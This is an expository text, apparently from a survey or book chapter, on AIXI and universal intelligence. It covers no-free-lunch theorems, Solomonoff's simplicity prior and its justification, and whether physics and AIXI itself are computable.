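A guessing rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four rows, so there are sixteen possible rules. Either guess is right for one of the two labellings in a row, so every rule is right for four of the eight labellings. If the eight are equally likely, every rule is right exactly half the time. A rule that continues the pattern, by guessing 0 after 00 and 1 after 11, does no better than one that guesses 1 after 00 and 0 after 11.

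The general theorem covers any finite number of items and allows for noisy labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, discuss what it assumes:

- All possible labellings are equally probable.
- Only guesses about unseen items count. Most learning theory also counts items that were among the examples.
- A guess is simply right or wrong. With other ways of scoring errors, the theorem may not hold.
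- The learner is a fixed rule that takes the examples as input and nothing else.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give an example in which every guessing rule has the same distribution of scores, not just the same average. On three mornings, someone guesses whether the day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule is right all three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three histories, and never in the remaining one.

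### Searching for the best value

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem concerns a searcher that looks for the highest value of an unknown function by checking one point after another. In drug design, for example, each point could be a mixture of chemicals, and its value the patient's chance of recovery. The theorem assumes that the numbers of points and values are finite, that all functions are equally probable, and that the searcher never checks the same point twice. Under these assumptions, no method does better on average than checking points at random. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) points out that a method that climbs towards higher values would find the highest no faster than one that heads downhill.

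Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint later showed that the theorem holds if and only if any two functions that have the same values in a different order are equally probable. For example, suppose one of three boxes contains a prize. If each box is equally likely to contain it, finding it takes two tries on average, whatever the order of opening. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, opening the likeliest box first takes 1.75 tries on average, and opening it last takes 2.25.

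Researchers disagree about how far the result extends beyond finite problems. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) says it does not apply to continuous functions, because they cannot satisfy its assumptions. Everitt and colleagues say the answer depends on how one generalises the theorem.

### Edmonds's argument

Edmonds (2008), in *The social embedding of intelligence*, argued that learning is an essential component of intelligence, and that a universal intelligence is therefore impossible. With Wolpert's theorem as the missing step, the argument is:

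1. Intelligence requires learning.
2. Over all possible problems, no method of learning is better than any other.
3. So no agent can be more intelligent than the rest over all possible problems.

AIXI acts as well as learns, so the argument needs a version of the theorem for agents. In a simple version, the agent's lifetime is fixed and every deterministic environment is equally likely. Whatever the agent does, its next percept is then equally likely to be any of the possible percepts, so every policy has the same expected reward. Bill Hibbard proved a No-Free-Lunch result in 2009 for a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that uses finite-state machines.

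Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence because their measure does not weight environments evenly. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) make the same point about AIXI in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. In the three-item example, suppose that 000 has four times the weight of 001, as it would if its program were two bits shorter. After seeing 00, guessing 0 is right with probability 0.8 and guessing 1 with probability 0.2. If the other six labellings each have the same weight as 001, the rule that guesses 0 after 00 is right with probability 7/11 overall, and the same rule changed to guess 1 after 00 is right with probability 4/11.

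Uneven weights do not always help. If 000 and 001 both had four times the weight of the other labellings, every rule would still be right half the time. Lattimore and Hutter note that some uneven distributions have this kind of symmetry, but that Solomonoff's prior does not.

The reply defeats Edmonds's inference. The even average is also a poor standard for intelligence, because it describes a world in which experience is useless. Lattimore and Hutter observe that if people had seen a blue sky for a thousand years, even weights would make a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. R. B. Rao and colleagues called such a world "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

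A weaker theorem does not need equal weights, and it does apply to AIXI. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that for any learning rule that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. For instance, a learner that guesses 0 after 00 is wrong if the sequence is 001. Even Solomonoff's predictor gets every bit wrong on a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its guess. No program can print that sequence, because if one could, the predictor would make at most K mistakes on it. So if a universal intelligence has to succeed wherever any agent could, Edmonds is right that it cannot exist, as the heaven-and-hell environments already showed. But Legg and Hutter require only a high average over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones.

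But this leaves them with a new question. Why should the simple ones have more weight?

### What a preference for simplicity gains

The answer is more interesting if the preference makes a large difference. Lattimore and Hutter studied how much it helps learning. They first assumed that labellings occur with the probabilities of Solomonoff's prior, and proved that some learner then does better than chance, at least when there are enough items and only a fixed number of them are unseen.

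The proof considers a learner that has seen only 1s. The labelling that gives every item a 1 has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed level however many items there are. Any labelling with an exception among the unseen items needs a longer program as the number of items grows, so its weight shrinks towards zero. The learner therefore does better than chance by guessing 1. If it has seen any 0s, it can at least match chance. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it shows only that there is some advantage.

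Their second result is stronger. They defined a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. If a K-bit program can label all n items, and the examples are a small random fraction θ of them, then the learner's error rate on the rest is at most about

$$\frac{2K}{\theta n}$$

With a million items, a 100-bit program and one item in ten as an example, that is 0.2%. The full bound also includes constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each, but it would still be below 1% here.

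The examples have to be well spread. Suppose the items are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label of each is its first digit. A learner that sees the first eight in order sees only the label 0, so it will probably guess 0 for the remaining eight and be wrong every time. If a coin toss for each item decides whether the learner sees it, the learner will probably find the rule.

This bound holds for each simple labelling separately, so it does not depend on how common simple labellings are. For a labelling whose shortest program is about as long as the list of labels, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

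Kinds of structure other than simplicity can also help a learner. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) considers a textbook version of the theorem, in which a learner may fail unless the amount of data is comparable to the number of possible inputs. If most cases come from a small part of the possible inputs, much less data is enough. For example, if only a hundred of a million possible inputs ever occur, the number of examples needed is closer to a hundred than a million, even if the labels follow no simple rule.

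### Why search gains so little

The theorem for search also fails under the universal prior. Everitt and colleagues compare two functions, each 0 everywhere except at one point, where it is 1. A short program describes the function if that point is the first one, but the program may need about twenty more bits to specify an arbitrary point among a million. The two functions have the same values in a different order, but the prior gives them different weights, like the boxes with unequal chances of containing the prize. So in any large enough search space, some methods are better than others.

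They also proved that the gain is limited. A function that is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else is called a needle in a haystack, because checking a wrong point only rules out that point. If the needle is equally likely to be at any of N points, no method can find it in fewer than (N + 1)/2 checks on average. Yet these functions are simple. With a million points, they are about as simple as the lock with a 20-bit code in the previous section, whereas a typical function with values of 0 and 1 takes about a million bits to describe.

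Because needle functions are simple, the universal prior gives them at least a fixed share of the total weight, however large the space. If that share were one in a thousand, even the best possible searcher would need on average at least 500 checks in a space of a million points, and at least 500,000 in a space of a billion. Even an uncomputable searcher can therefore beat random search only by a constant factor.

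Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into the limit, because the constants may be tiny. For a computable searcher with a 100-bit description, their proof guarantees only that the average number of checks is at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the number of points, a bound too low to matter in practice. More importantly, they conclude that simplicity alone does not determine how hard a function is to search. Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, and intelligence hardly helps in some of them.

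### Simplicity in neural networks

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) looks for a bias towards simplicity in neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI. It uses functions that take seven binary digits and return a single binary digit. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Averaged over all these functions, every learner's error rate on unseen inputs is 50%, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

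The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues sampled a neural network's internal settings at random, before any training, and examined which functions resulted. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with a function's probability falling roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity. They estimated complexity with a standard compression algorithm because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. When the function to be learned was relatively simple, the network did better than chance on unseen inputs, as did a much cruder learner that considered only hypotheses below a set level of complexity.

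This is evidence that a preference for simplicity works in practice, and that ordinary networks have one before training. But Sterkenburg doubts that we can conclude much from it about Solomonoff's prior. The preference that Mingard and colleagues found matches one type of compression algorithm. Any method of prediction prefers short descriptions in *some* language, because one can always invent a language that gives short descriptions to whatever the method treats as likely. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data a network's particular preference suits.

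### Why past success is not enough

Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets and machine-learning models share a low-complexity structure, which allows one type of model to work in many fields. By David Hume's eighteenth-century argument, it is circular to give simple worlds more weight because this preference has worked so far, since past success is a guide to future success only if the future resembles the past.

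In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) turned Hume's objection into a theorem. They do not dispute that real data have simple structure, but ask what the data are simple relative to, and why future data should be simple too. Suppose a learner has solved a hundred three-item problems, and the answer was always 000 or 111. The list of answers labels problems just as each answer labels items, so the counting argument applies again. If all possible lists are equally likely, each of the eight possible answers to the next problem still has probability 1/8.

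They also apply this to evolution, using the example of an enormous population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings a number, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. After 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have functions that are right for those three numbers. If the original population was an even sample of all possible functions, only one survivor in nineteen will get a new fourth number right, which is no better than chance. For natural selection to produce creatures that cope with new numbers, some functions have to be more common than others from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this was true of real evolution because molecules form simple circuits more often than complex ones.

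A more elaborate method of choosing assumptions has the same problem. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that any procedure for deciding whether one's assumptions are adequate has assumptions of its own. The success of simple theories is still a good reason to use them for anyone who already trusts experience, as nearly everyone does, but it can't justify that trust.

### Even weights need a reason too

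Wolpert accepted from the beginning that some methods work better than others in the real world. But he denied that anyone can justify a method without an assumption about the world, and he put the burden of proof on whoever uses one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that he also defended weighting all problems evenly. As many weightings favour method A over method B as favour B over A, so he called even weights "the average case".

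Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the question up a level, because it assumes that all ways of weighting problems deserve equal weight. They think Wolpert's critics accepted the burden of proof too readily. Wolpert seems to treat the weights as physical chances with which the universe produces learning problems, and he has given no reason to believe that such chances exist, let alone that they are equal.

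In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert put more emphasis on a formula that does not need equal weights. In this formula, a learner's performance depends on how well two lists of numbers match, one describing the learner and the other describing the world. Each list has one entry for every possible target function. In the three-item example, after the labels 00, the world's list might be 0.8 for 000 and 0.2 for 001. A learner that guesses 0 has the list 1 and 0. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0.8, the probability that the learner is right. If the world's list is 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 0.5 for every learner. So Wolpert and AIXI's defenders agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone can know the world's list in advance.

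Everitt and colleagues argue that if some unknown program generated the function, it is more natural to treat programs evenly than to treat functions evenly. A toy programming language shows the difference. A program that starts with 0 has one more bit, and prints that bit three times. A program that starts with 1 has three more bits, and prints them as they are. If we choose each bit of the program by tossing a fair coin, 000 can come from the program 00, with probability 1/4, or from 1000, with probability 1/16, so its total probability is 5/16. The only program for 001 is 1001, so its probability is 1/16. After seeing 00, a learner that guesses 0 is right with probability 5/6, even though each bit of the program was equally likely to be 0 or 1.

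This argument is a good reply to the view that equal weights on all labellings are the only neutral choice. But the result depends on the programming language, so it does not show that the simplest labelling deserves the most weight. If programs that start with 0 printed their second bit twice and then its opposite, the same coin tosses would make 001 five times as likely as 000. The argument also assumes that the world is computable.

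### Reasons that do not assume a simple world

One reason to prefer shorter programs is mathematical. There are infinitely many programs, and their weights add up to no more than one. At most a thousand of them can have a weight of one in a thousand or more, so all programs beyond some length must have less. Any agent that gives every program some weight therefore has to favour short programs eventually. But this preference may begin only after the first trillion programs, which the agent can rank in any order.

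Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's guarantees need even less than this. The predictor is reliable because every computable hypothesis has some weight. The proof that it makes at most K mistakes also works for a hypothesis with any other starting weight w, with log₂(1/w) in place of K. An agent that gave some complicated hypotheses a large weight would still learn every computable sequence, but it would learn those complicated sequences sooner and some simple ones later. He concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

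Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical theory of learning from examples, offers another reason to prefer simplicity. A learner that chooses from a huge set of hypotheses will often find one that fits its examples by luck. With a small set this is less likely, so performance on the examples is a better guide to performance on new cases. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), Sterkenburg uses this theory to justify giving up some accuracy on the examples for simplicity. He has said that an earlier version of the argument does not assume the truth is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that "simplicity" is a vague word, and that science finds simplicity and complexity side by side throughout nature.

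Ebtekar and colleagues make the objection more precise with an example. It uses functions that map whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, with arithmetic that wraps around after 18. One set contains every function of the form ax + b, and another contains every function of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Both sets have 361 members, so learning theory gives the same protection against overfitting with either. Most people would call the first set simpler, even though the two are the same size. A small set is useful only if it contains a good approximation to the truth, and the theory provides no way to identify which small set does.

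Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this limitation. In their view, many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses that the user has chosen for the problem. Such a method is justified if it does as well as possible with whatever set it receives. That is why choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the examples is better than choosing the one with the most, even though Wolpert's theorem ranks the two methods equally. The user has to justify the set of hypotheses separately, case by case.

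AIXI earns the highest average reward under the universal prior, but this justifies AIXI only relative to that prior's choice of hypotheses and weights. The result therefore can't show that Hutter freed the designer from making that choice.

### Accessible instead of simple

Ebtekar and colleagues offer a different answer, building on work by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. They give up the idea that some hypotheses are simple in an absolute sense, and instead favour hypotheses that are *accessible*, meaning easy to reach from what one already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to find it. They therefore give Solomonoff's predictor access to all the information its user has, and measure the length of programs that can draw on that information.

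They score a prediction by how surprising the actual outcome was. An outcome to which the predictor gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss costs one bit and an outcome predicted with certainty costs nothing. Let q be the user's information, x the data, and p the code of a rival predictor. Then

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; MI^q(p:x)+c$$

The left side is how much worse Solomonoff's predictor does than the rival. MI is the number of bits of information about x that the rival's code contains and q does not, and c is a constant that depends only on the universal machine. A rival with the results of thirty coin tosses written into its code can win by about thirty bits, but without such information it can win by no more than c, however clever its design. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create the missing information.

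The theorem holds for every possible sequence, simple or not, so it avoids Hume's circle. It can cover every sequence because its guarantee is only relative. If the sun fails to rise tomorrow, Solomonoff's predictor may be badly wrong, but no predictor the user could have obtained would have done much better. For prediction, this is the best available answer to why one should weight hypotheses by program length.

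Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so it is not accessible if accessible methods must be ones people could use. Sterkenburg had made this point about earlier arguments of the same type. Any program that approximates the predictor loses the guarantee of learning every computable sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is not a practical method, and present it as the best possible inference with unlimited computing power. That is enough for a definition like AIXI, which already assumes such power.

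The theorem concerns only prediction, which is a more serious limitation for AIXI. It compares two predictors on the same data, whereas two agents that act differently receive different data. It also does not protect against dogmatic priors. Accessibility therefore supports how AIXI learns from its percepts more than how it chooses its actions.

### What a definition of intelligence needs

Hume's problem applies to everyone who learns from experience. People also rely on patterns continuing and can't prove that they will, so the problem can't be a reason to call AIXI less intelligent than a person.

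Intelligence tests already reward a preference for simple explanations, and not only in questions about numbers. In Raven's progressive matrices, a nonverbal test, each question shows a series of shapes and asks which comes next. Legg and Hutter note that the correct answer is always the one that continues the simplest pattern. Examiners can use the test without first proving that the universe is simple. Human tests also face the problem of choosing weights, because an overall score has to combine different abilities and cultures differ in which ones they value.

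So Legg and Hutter can defend their weights as part of what "intelligent" means, without claiming that the weights describe the world. But they can predict that AIXI would outperform other agents in our world only if our world is fairly simple on whichever universal machine AIXI uses, and no theorem about averages over all possible worlds can show whether it is.

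## Evidence from physics on whether the world is computable

AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, so its guarantees cover our world only if some program describes that world, at least approximately. Some critics think this assumes too much about physics. Others think the class of all computable worlds is so wide that we learn almost nothing about our world by assuming it belongs to that class.

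### What AIXI assumes

AIXI assumes that a single program can calculate, to any chosen precision, the probability of every possible next percept after any history and action. The program may take longer than the age of the universe to run, and nobody has to know which program it is. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considered this a very weak assumption because he thought every valid physical theory meets it.

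Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish a "bold" thesis from a "super-bold" one. The bold thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The super-bold thesis is that a program can also answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about the whole of the future, such as whether the solar system is stable. AIXI does not need the super-bold thesis, because no percept contains the answer to a question about the whole of the future. It needs only something like the bold thesis, restricted to what reaches its sensors.

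For an agent with a finite lifetime, the important question is whether a fairly short program describes its percepts well. Such an agent has finitely many possible histories, so a program could contain a table of the percept probabilities for all of them, rounded to any chosen accuracy. Every environment is therefore computable in this approximate sense over a finite lifetime, but the universal prior would give such a long program practically no weight. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore add that the environment should have "a reasonable program size on a natural Turing machine".

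### Chance, chaos and quantum mechanics

Copeland and Shagrir argue that genuine randomness could make the bold thesis false, because Alonzo Church showed in 1940 that no program can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence. Such randomness isn't a problem for AIXI, because its hypotheses only have to supply probabilities.

A chaotic system magnifies small differences. Copeland and Shagrir describe an imaginary particle that bounces between mirrors inside a square, where any error in the starting position doubles with each round. Predicting the position to within 1/2 after 100 rounds requires knowing the starting position to 101 binary digits. A program can handle 101 digits as easily as ten. If the agent has not measured them all, the program can treat the missing digits as coin tosses and work out the resulting probabilities. The probabilities are therefore still computable, even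 though chaos limits what anyone can predict.

Quantum mechanics also supplies probabilities. Legg and Hutter say that these probabilities can be extremely hard to compute for some systems, but that the theory is not fundamentally uncomputable. Mathematicians have proved that it is computable in important cases. Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, reports Ning Zhong's proof that a program can compute how the quantum state of a single particle changes under an external force. Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, describes a 1983 result by John Baez for any number of electrically charged particles.

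Quantum computers would solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer could solve the same problems with enough time. For example, it can simulate 50 quantum bits by keeping track of 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁵. The extra computation doesn't affect the weight AIXI gives a hypothesis, because the universal prior depends on a program's length, not its running time.

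### A wave of uncomputable height

The wave equation, which describes sound and light in classical physics, is a more serious candidate for uncomputable physics. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave in three dimensions can start in a computable state and later reach an uncomputable one. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) gives a version in which the height of the wave at one point and time is not a computable number.

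The reason is that waves can focus. Suppose that a wave starts at rest, that its initial height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a centre, and that it travels one unit of distance per unit of time. Its height at the centre at time t is then

$$u(0,t)=f(t)+t\,f'(t)$$

where f′ is the slope of the initial wave. A ripple only 0.001 high that repeats every 0.001 units has a slope of up to about 6, so it can change the height at the centre at time 1 by about 6. A program can calculate f to any accuracy while ignoring ever smaller ripples, but those ripples may still affect the slope. So f can be computable even though f′ is not. In one dimension this problem does not arise. The solution given in *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) contains no slope, and for a wave that starts at rest it is just the average of two shifted copies of the initial wave.

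Weihrauch considered whether anyone could use the three-dimensional wave to compute something that no Turing machine can, and rejected three ways of trying:

1. Prepare the initial wave exactly. This means meeting infinitely many conditions, and measurements can guarantee only finitely many.
2. Prepare better and better approximations to its height. The later states need not settle down to the right answer, because small ripples can have large effects.
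3. Control the slope as well. The later states would then approach the right answer, but no program can list the conditions on the slope, so nobody would know what to prepare.

Even Kieu, who proposes a different way to outdo Turing machines, says in *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability* that the wave method would work only if the equation held for the physical wave and the measurement were infinitely precise. Real sound consists of moving molecules, so the equation only approximates it. From Baez's proof, Pratt concludes that the result depends on physics being classical.

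A finite agent would not receive uncomputable percepts from a wave whose height is an uncomputable number, because it would read the height to only a few decimal places, and any finite string of digits is computable. But Pour-El and Richards showed that a simple equation does not guarantee computable behaviour, so defenders of AIXI cannot assume that the world is computable just because the laws of physics are short.

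### Penrose's proposal

Roger Penrose suggests that the mind relies on uncomputable physics. As Calude, Campbell and colleagues summarise his view in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, conscious thinking does not follow an algorithm, and the laws responsible for it probably lie in a "no-man's-land" between classical and quantum physics.

Penrose's main argument, which J. R. Lucas had used before him, is based on Gödel's theorem. For a consistent formal system F, the true sentence that F cannot prove amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence", and Penrose and Lucas claim that people can see it is true but no machine can. Hutter answers in his slides with the sentence "J.R. Lucas cannot consistently assert that this sentence is true". Everyone else can, so Lucas is in the same position as the machine. A more direct problem is that a person can see that F's sentence is true only by knowing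 that F is consistent, and nobody would know that for a system complicated enough to describe a human brain.

The argument therefore doesn't establish that physics is uncomputable, though Penrose's conclusion could still be true. If it is, it would affect AIXI more than the wave does, because people are part of an agent's environment. If no program could give the probabilities of what a mathematician says next, an ordinary conversation would give the agent a series of uncomputable percepts. But Penrose has not produced the new physical theory, so there is nothing to test yet.

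### Computers near black holes

General relativity permits spacetimes in which one traveller's endless future lies entirely within another's finite past. Itamar Pitowsky in 1987, and István Németi at about the same time, proposed using this to solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can answer this in every case.

In the version that Copeland and Shagrir describe, an observer writes down 0, for "never stops", and sends the program to a computer that can run forever. The computer runs the program and sends back a signal only if the program stops. If a signal arrives within an hour, the observer changes the 0 to a 1. After that hour the answer is correct, even if the computer has run forever. Németi and his colleagues suggest that huge, slowly rotating black holes might provide a suitable spacetime.

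An agent in the observer's position would receive percepts that no single program could predict for every question. But John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that the signal would gain so much energy on its way to the observer that it could destroy the receiver. The computer would also need unlimited memory, and Scott Aaronson has argued that the matter and energy this would require would conflict with basic principles of quantum gravity. Supporters of the idea have proposed solutions to both problems, but nobody has built or observed such a machine.

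### What uncomputable answers would cost

Even a working machine of this kind might cause AIXI to make few prediction errors. Suppose the machine reports, for each of the first million programs in a standard list, whether the program ever stops. A short program can print all these answers if it contains the number of programs that stop, which takes about 20 bits to write down. It runs all million programs side by side until that many have stopped, then prints that the rest never will. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most K mistakes on a sequence that a K-bit program can print, so it would get at most about 20 answers wrong, plus a fixed number for the length of the rest of the program. Doubling the number of questions would raise this limit by only about one.

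The digits of Ω, the probability that a random program stops, would be much harder to predict. They contain the same information in compressed form, so no program much shorter than the digits can print them. To AIXI they would look like coin tosses, even though every digit is fixed. An uncomputable source is therefore a serious problem for AIXI only if its output contains patterns that no short program can capture, even over a finite stretch. None of the physical proposals gives reason to expect a natural source of that kind.

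### Infinite materials

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no general method can determine whether a material has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the difference between a material's lowest and second-lowest energies, and it largely determines how the material behaves at low temperatures. The paper constructs a family of imaginary materials, each a flat lattice of particles that interact only with their neighbours. Each material corresponds to an input for a universal Turing machine. The material has a gap of at least 1 if the machine halts on that input, and no gap if the machine runs forever. A general method for finding spectral gaps would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

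The theorem applies to the limit of an infinitely large lattice. A program can calculate the energies of any finite sample from a finite table of numbers, so an agent in a laboratory would receive computable percepts, but it could not in general extrapolate from them. As *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) explains, a material may appear to have a gap over a wide range of sizes and lose it at a larger size, or the reverse. Copeland and Shagrir add that the size at which the change occurs is uncomputable.

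This is at most a counterexample to the super-bold thesis. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* calls such results "routine", because they arise in any system from which one could build a Turing machine, including colliding billiard balls. The state of such a system at any given time is still computable from its starting state.

The result may also depend on perfectly tuned materials. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, studied a one-dimensional version and added a tiny extra energy term at each particle. However weak that term is, a program can then decide whether the material has a gap by checking chains up to a length that depends on the term's strength but not on the Turing machine's input. Their proof covers only one family of materials and one type of disturbance, so undecidability might survive small disturbances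 in other materials.

### Is an uncomputable law likely?

Legg and Hutter first reply that no law in standard physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense, and that no experiment suggests there must be one. The proposed examples of uncomputable physics support this reply, since the wave requires infinite precision, the materials infinite size and the black-hole computer infinite memory, while Penrose's proposal depends on a theory that does not yet exist. Copeland and Shagrir are more cautious, and regard even the bold thesis as an open empirical question. But Legg and Hutter do not need certainty, since they claim only that it is "not unreasonable" to assume the world is computable.

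Their second reply is that discovering an uncomputable process would probably lead to a wider model of computation, on which one could base a new definition of intelligence. This is mathematically possible for prediction. Hutter points out that his error bounds hold for any countable set of hypotheses that have positive weights and include the truth. One could therefore include every process whose probabilities a program can approach in the limit, even if one can never know how close it has come. This would cover the digits of Ω, but no program could then approximate the predictor even in this weak sense.

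The second reply also implies that if physicists discovered such a process, an agent with the wider class could outperform AIXI in our world. AIXI would then no longer be the natural upper limit of intelligence, because it is universal only relative to Turing's model of computation.

### A world that is nearly computable

Legg and Hutter's third reply is that all known physics is computable, so a computable approximation to our universe would be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations. An agent that does well in many computable environments would then probably do well in our universe too.

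Hutter had already made this precise for prediction. Let μ be the true process and μ̂ a computable approximation to it. The information divergence between them is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who relies on μ̂ when μ is true. For example, treating a coin as fair when it lands heads 56% of the time costs about 0.01 bits per toss. If the divergence is at most d bits per step, the total divergence D between the truth and Solomonoff's predictor after n steps satisfies

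$$D_n \le K(\hat\mu)+n\,d$$

up to a constant that does not depend on n. The first term is the cost of learning the approximation, and the second is the cost of its being wrong. At 0.01 bits per step, the second term is 10 bits after 1,000 steps and 10,000 bits after a million.

The earlier bound on extra mistakes still holds with this larger total in place of K. The earlier example used a 100-bit program and an informed predictor that was wrong one time in ten. If that program is only an approximation, the bounds on Solomonoff's extra mistakes change as follows.

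| Predictions | If the program is exact | If it is off by 0.01 bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 305 | 327 |
| 10,000 | 665 | 1,022 |
| 1,000,000 | about 5,400 | about 66,900 |

The departure adds little to the possible error over the first thousand predictions, but over a million it is the main source. With an exact program, the bound on errors falls towards zero as a share of all predictions, but with a constant departure of 0.01 bits per prediction it never falls below about 6.6%.

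Some departures from computability matter much less, and an uncomputable constant of nature would be almost harmless. If space and time are continuous, most physical quantities have values that no program can calculate exactly. A coin's bias might then be an uncomputable number, which would strictly make the coin an uncomputable environment. But over n tosses a predictor needs the bias only to within about 1/√n, which for a million tosses is about one in a thousand, or ten bits. Hutter's bound therefore grows only with the logarithm of n.

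The third reply is less helpful in other cases. If the approximation gives probability zero to something that then happens, the divergence is infinite. A theory that predicts every measurement to the last digit has this problem at the first discrepancy, though a version that allows for small errors does not. The bound also limits only prediction error, not lost reward. Suppose a lever is always fatal, and the best short approximation gives even odds that it is safe. An agent that pulls it loses all its future reward, even though the predictor's loss grows by only one bit. To choose well, AIXI needs an approximation that is accurate about actions it has not yet tried, and accuracy in everyday situations does not guarantee that.

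A predictor that only approximates Solomonoff's has a further weakness. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider an opening sequence to which the ideal predictor gives a very small probability, say one in a million. They replace its next 10,000 predictions after that opening with even odds and leave the rest unchanged. Because the opening is so rare, this adds at most 0.01 bits to the average divergence. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, all 10,000 predictions become guesses. The extra error in a single complex environment can grow as 2 to the power of K, even though the weighted average over environments stays small. This weakness affects any program meant to imitate AIXI, but not AIXI itself.

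### Whether the class is too wide

The opposite objection is that AIXI considers far too many possible worlds, including ones where objects vanish when nobody looks at them and ones where gravity reverses once a week. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings. Physicists know a good deal that would narrow the class, for example that objects persist and that influences spread from place to place.

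Genewein and colleagues reply that narrowing the class means making strong extra assumptions, at least implicitly. Such assumptions can be wrong. A designer in 1890 might reasonably have excluded every world with chance in its basic laws, which would have ruled out quantum mechanics as most physicists now understand it. Hutter adds in his slides that an agent sees only a small part of the universe from its own point of view, so a general law may look quite different in its percepts. For example, objects vanish from a camera's recording when the camera turns away.

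Hutter also argues in his slides that pieces of general knowledge like this contain only a fixed amount of information and so "do not help much in theory", though they might in practice. If the knowledge takes 1,000 bits to state, a predictor that lacks it makes at most about 1,000 extra mistakes in a deterministic world, however long it runs. This argument is good for a predictor but weaker for an agent, as the lock with a 20-bit code showed. An agent that doesn't know about cliffs may walk off one and be destroyed before it can learn from the mistake.

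Hutter suggests giving AIXI this knowledge as data instead of building it into the class. Its first percept could be a copy of Wikipedia, which would lead the agent to give more weight to worlds like ours without ruling out that the encyclopedia is wrong. This answers the complaint for an AIXI that has received such data. It doesn't show that an AIXI without the data would do better in our world than an agent designed for it, and a critic who judges intelligence by success in our world can fairly prefer the agent designed for it.

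The two complaints are compatible, since the class could leave out our exact world and still contain countless irrelevant ones. Both affect prediction only through the sum K(μ̂) + nd. AIXI does well if a short program describes our world accurately for as long as the agent lives, even if no program describes it perfectly.

### What observations can establish

No finite series of observations can prove that the world is uncomputable, because for any finite record there is a program that prints it. Such observations also cannot prove that the world is computable, because a process might differ from the output of every program later, or in digits that nobody has yet measured. Even a working black-hole computer would be hard to recognise, because one could confirm its report that a program stops by running the program, but no amount of running could confirm a report that a program never stops.

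Physicists could still have good reason to believe in an uncomputable law. They might accept a theory because its computable predictions succeed, then find that some of its other predictions are uncomputable. Robert Geroch and James Hartle suggested in 1986 that quantum physics might require them to accept such a theory. The effect on AIXI would depend on how often and how strongly the uncomputable part affected what an agent sees. An uncomputable law could weaken the guarantees about AIXI's performance in our world, but it would not show that AIXI's behaviour is unintelligent, just as nobody would call Newton less intelligent if the laws of physics turned out to be uncomputable.

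## AIXI's own uncomputability and its absence from the world it models

AIXI is uncomputable whether or not the world is computable. The reason goes back to the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program will stop. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

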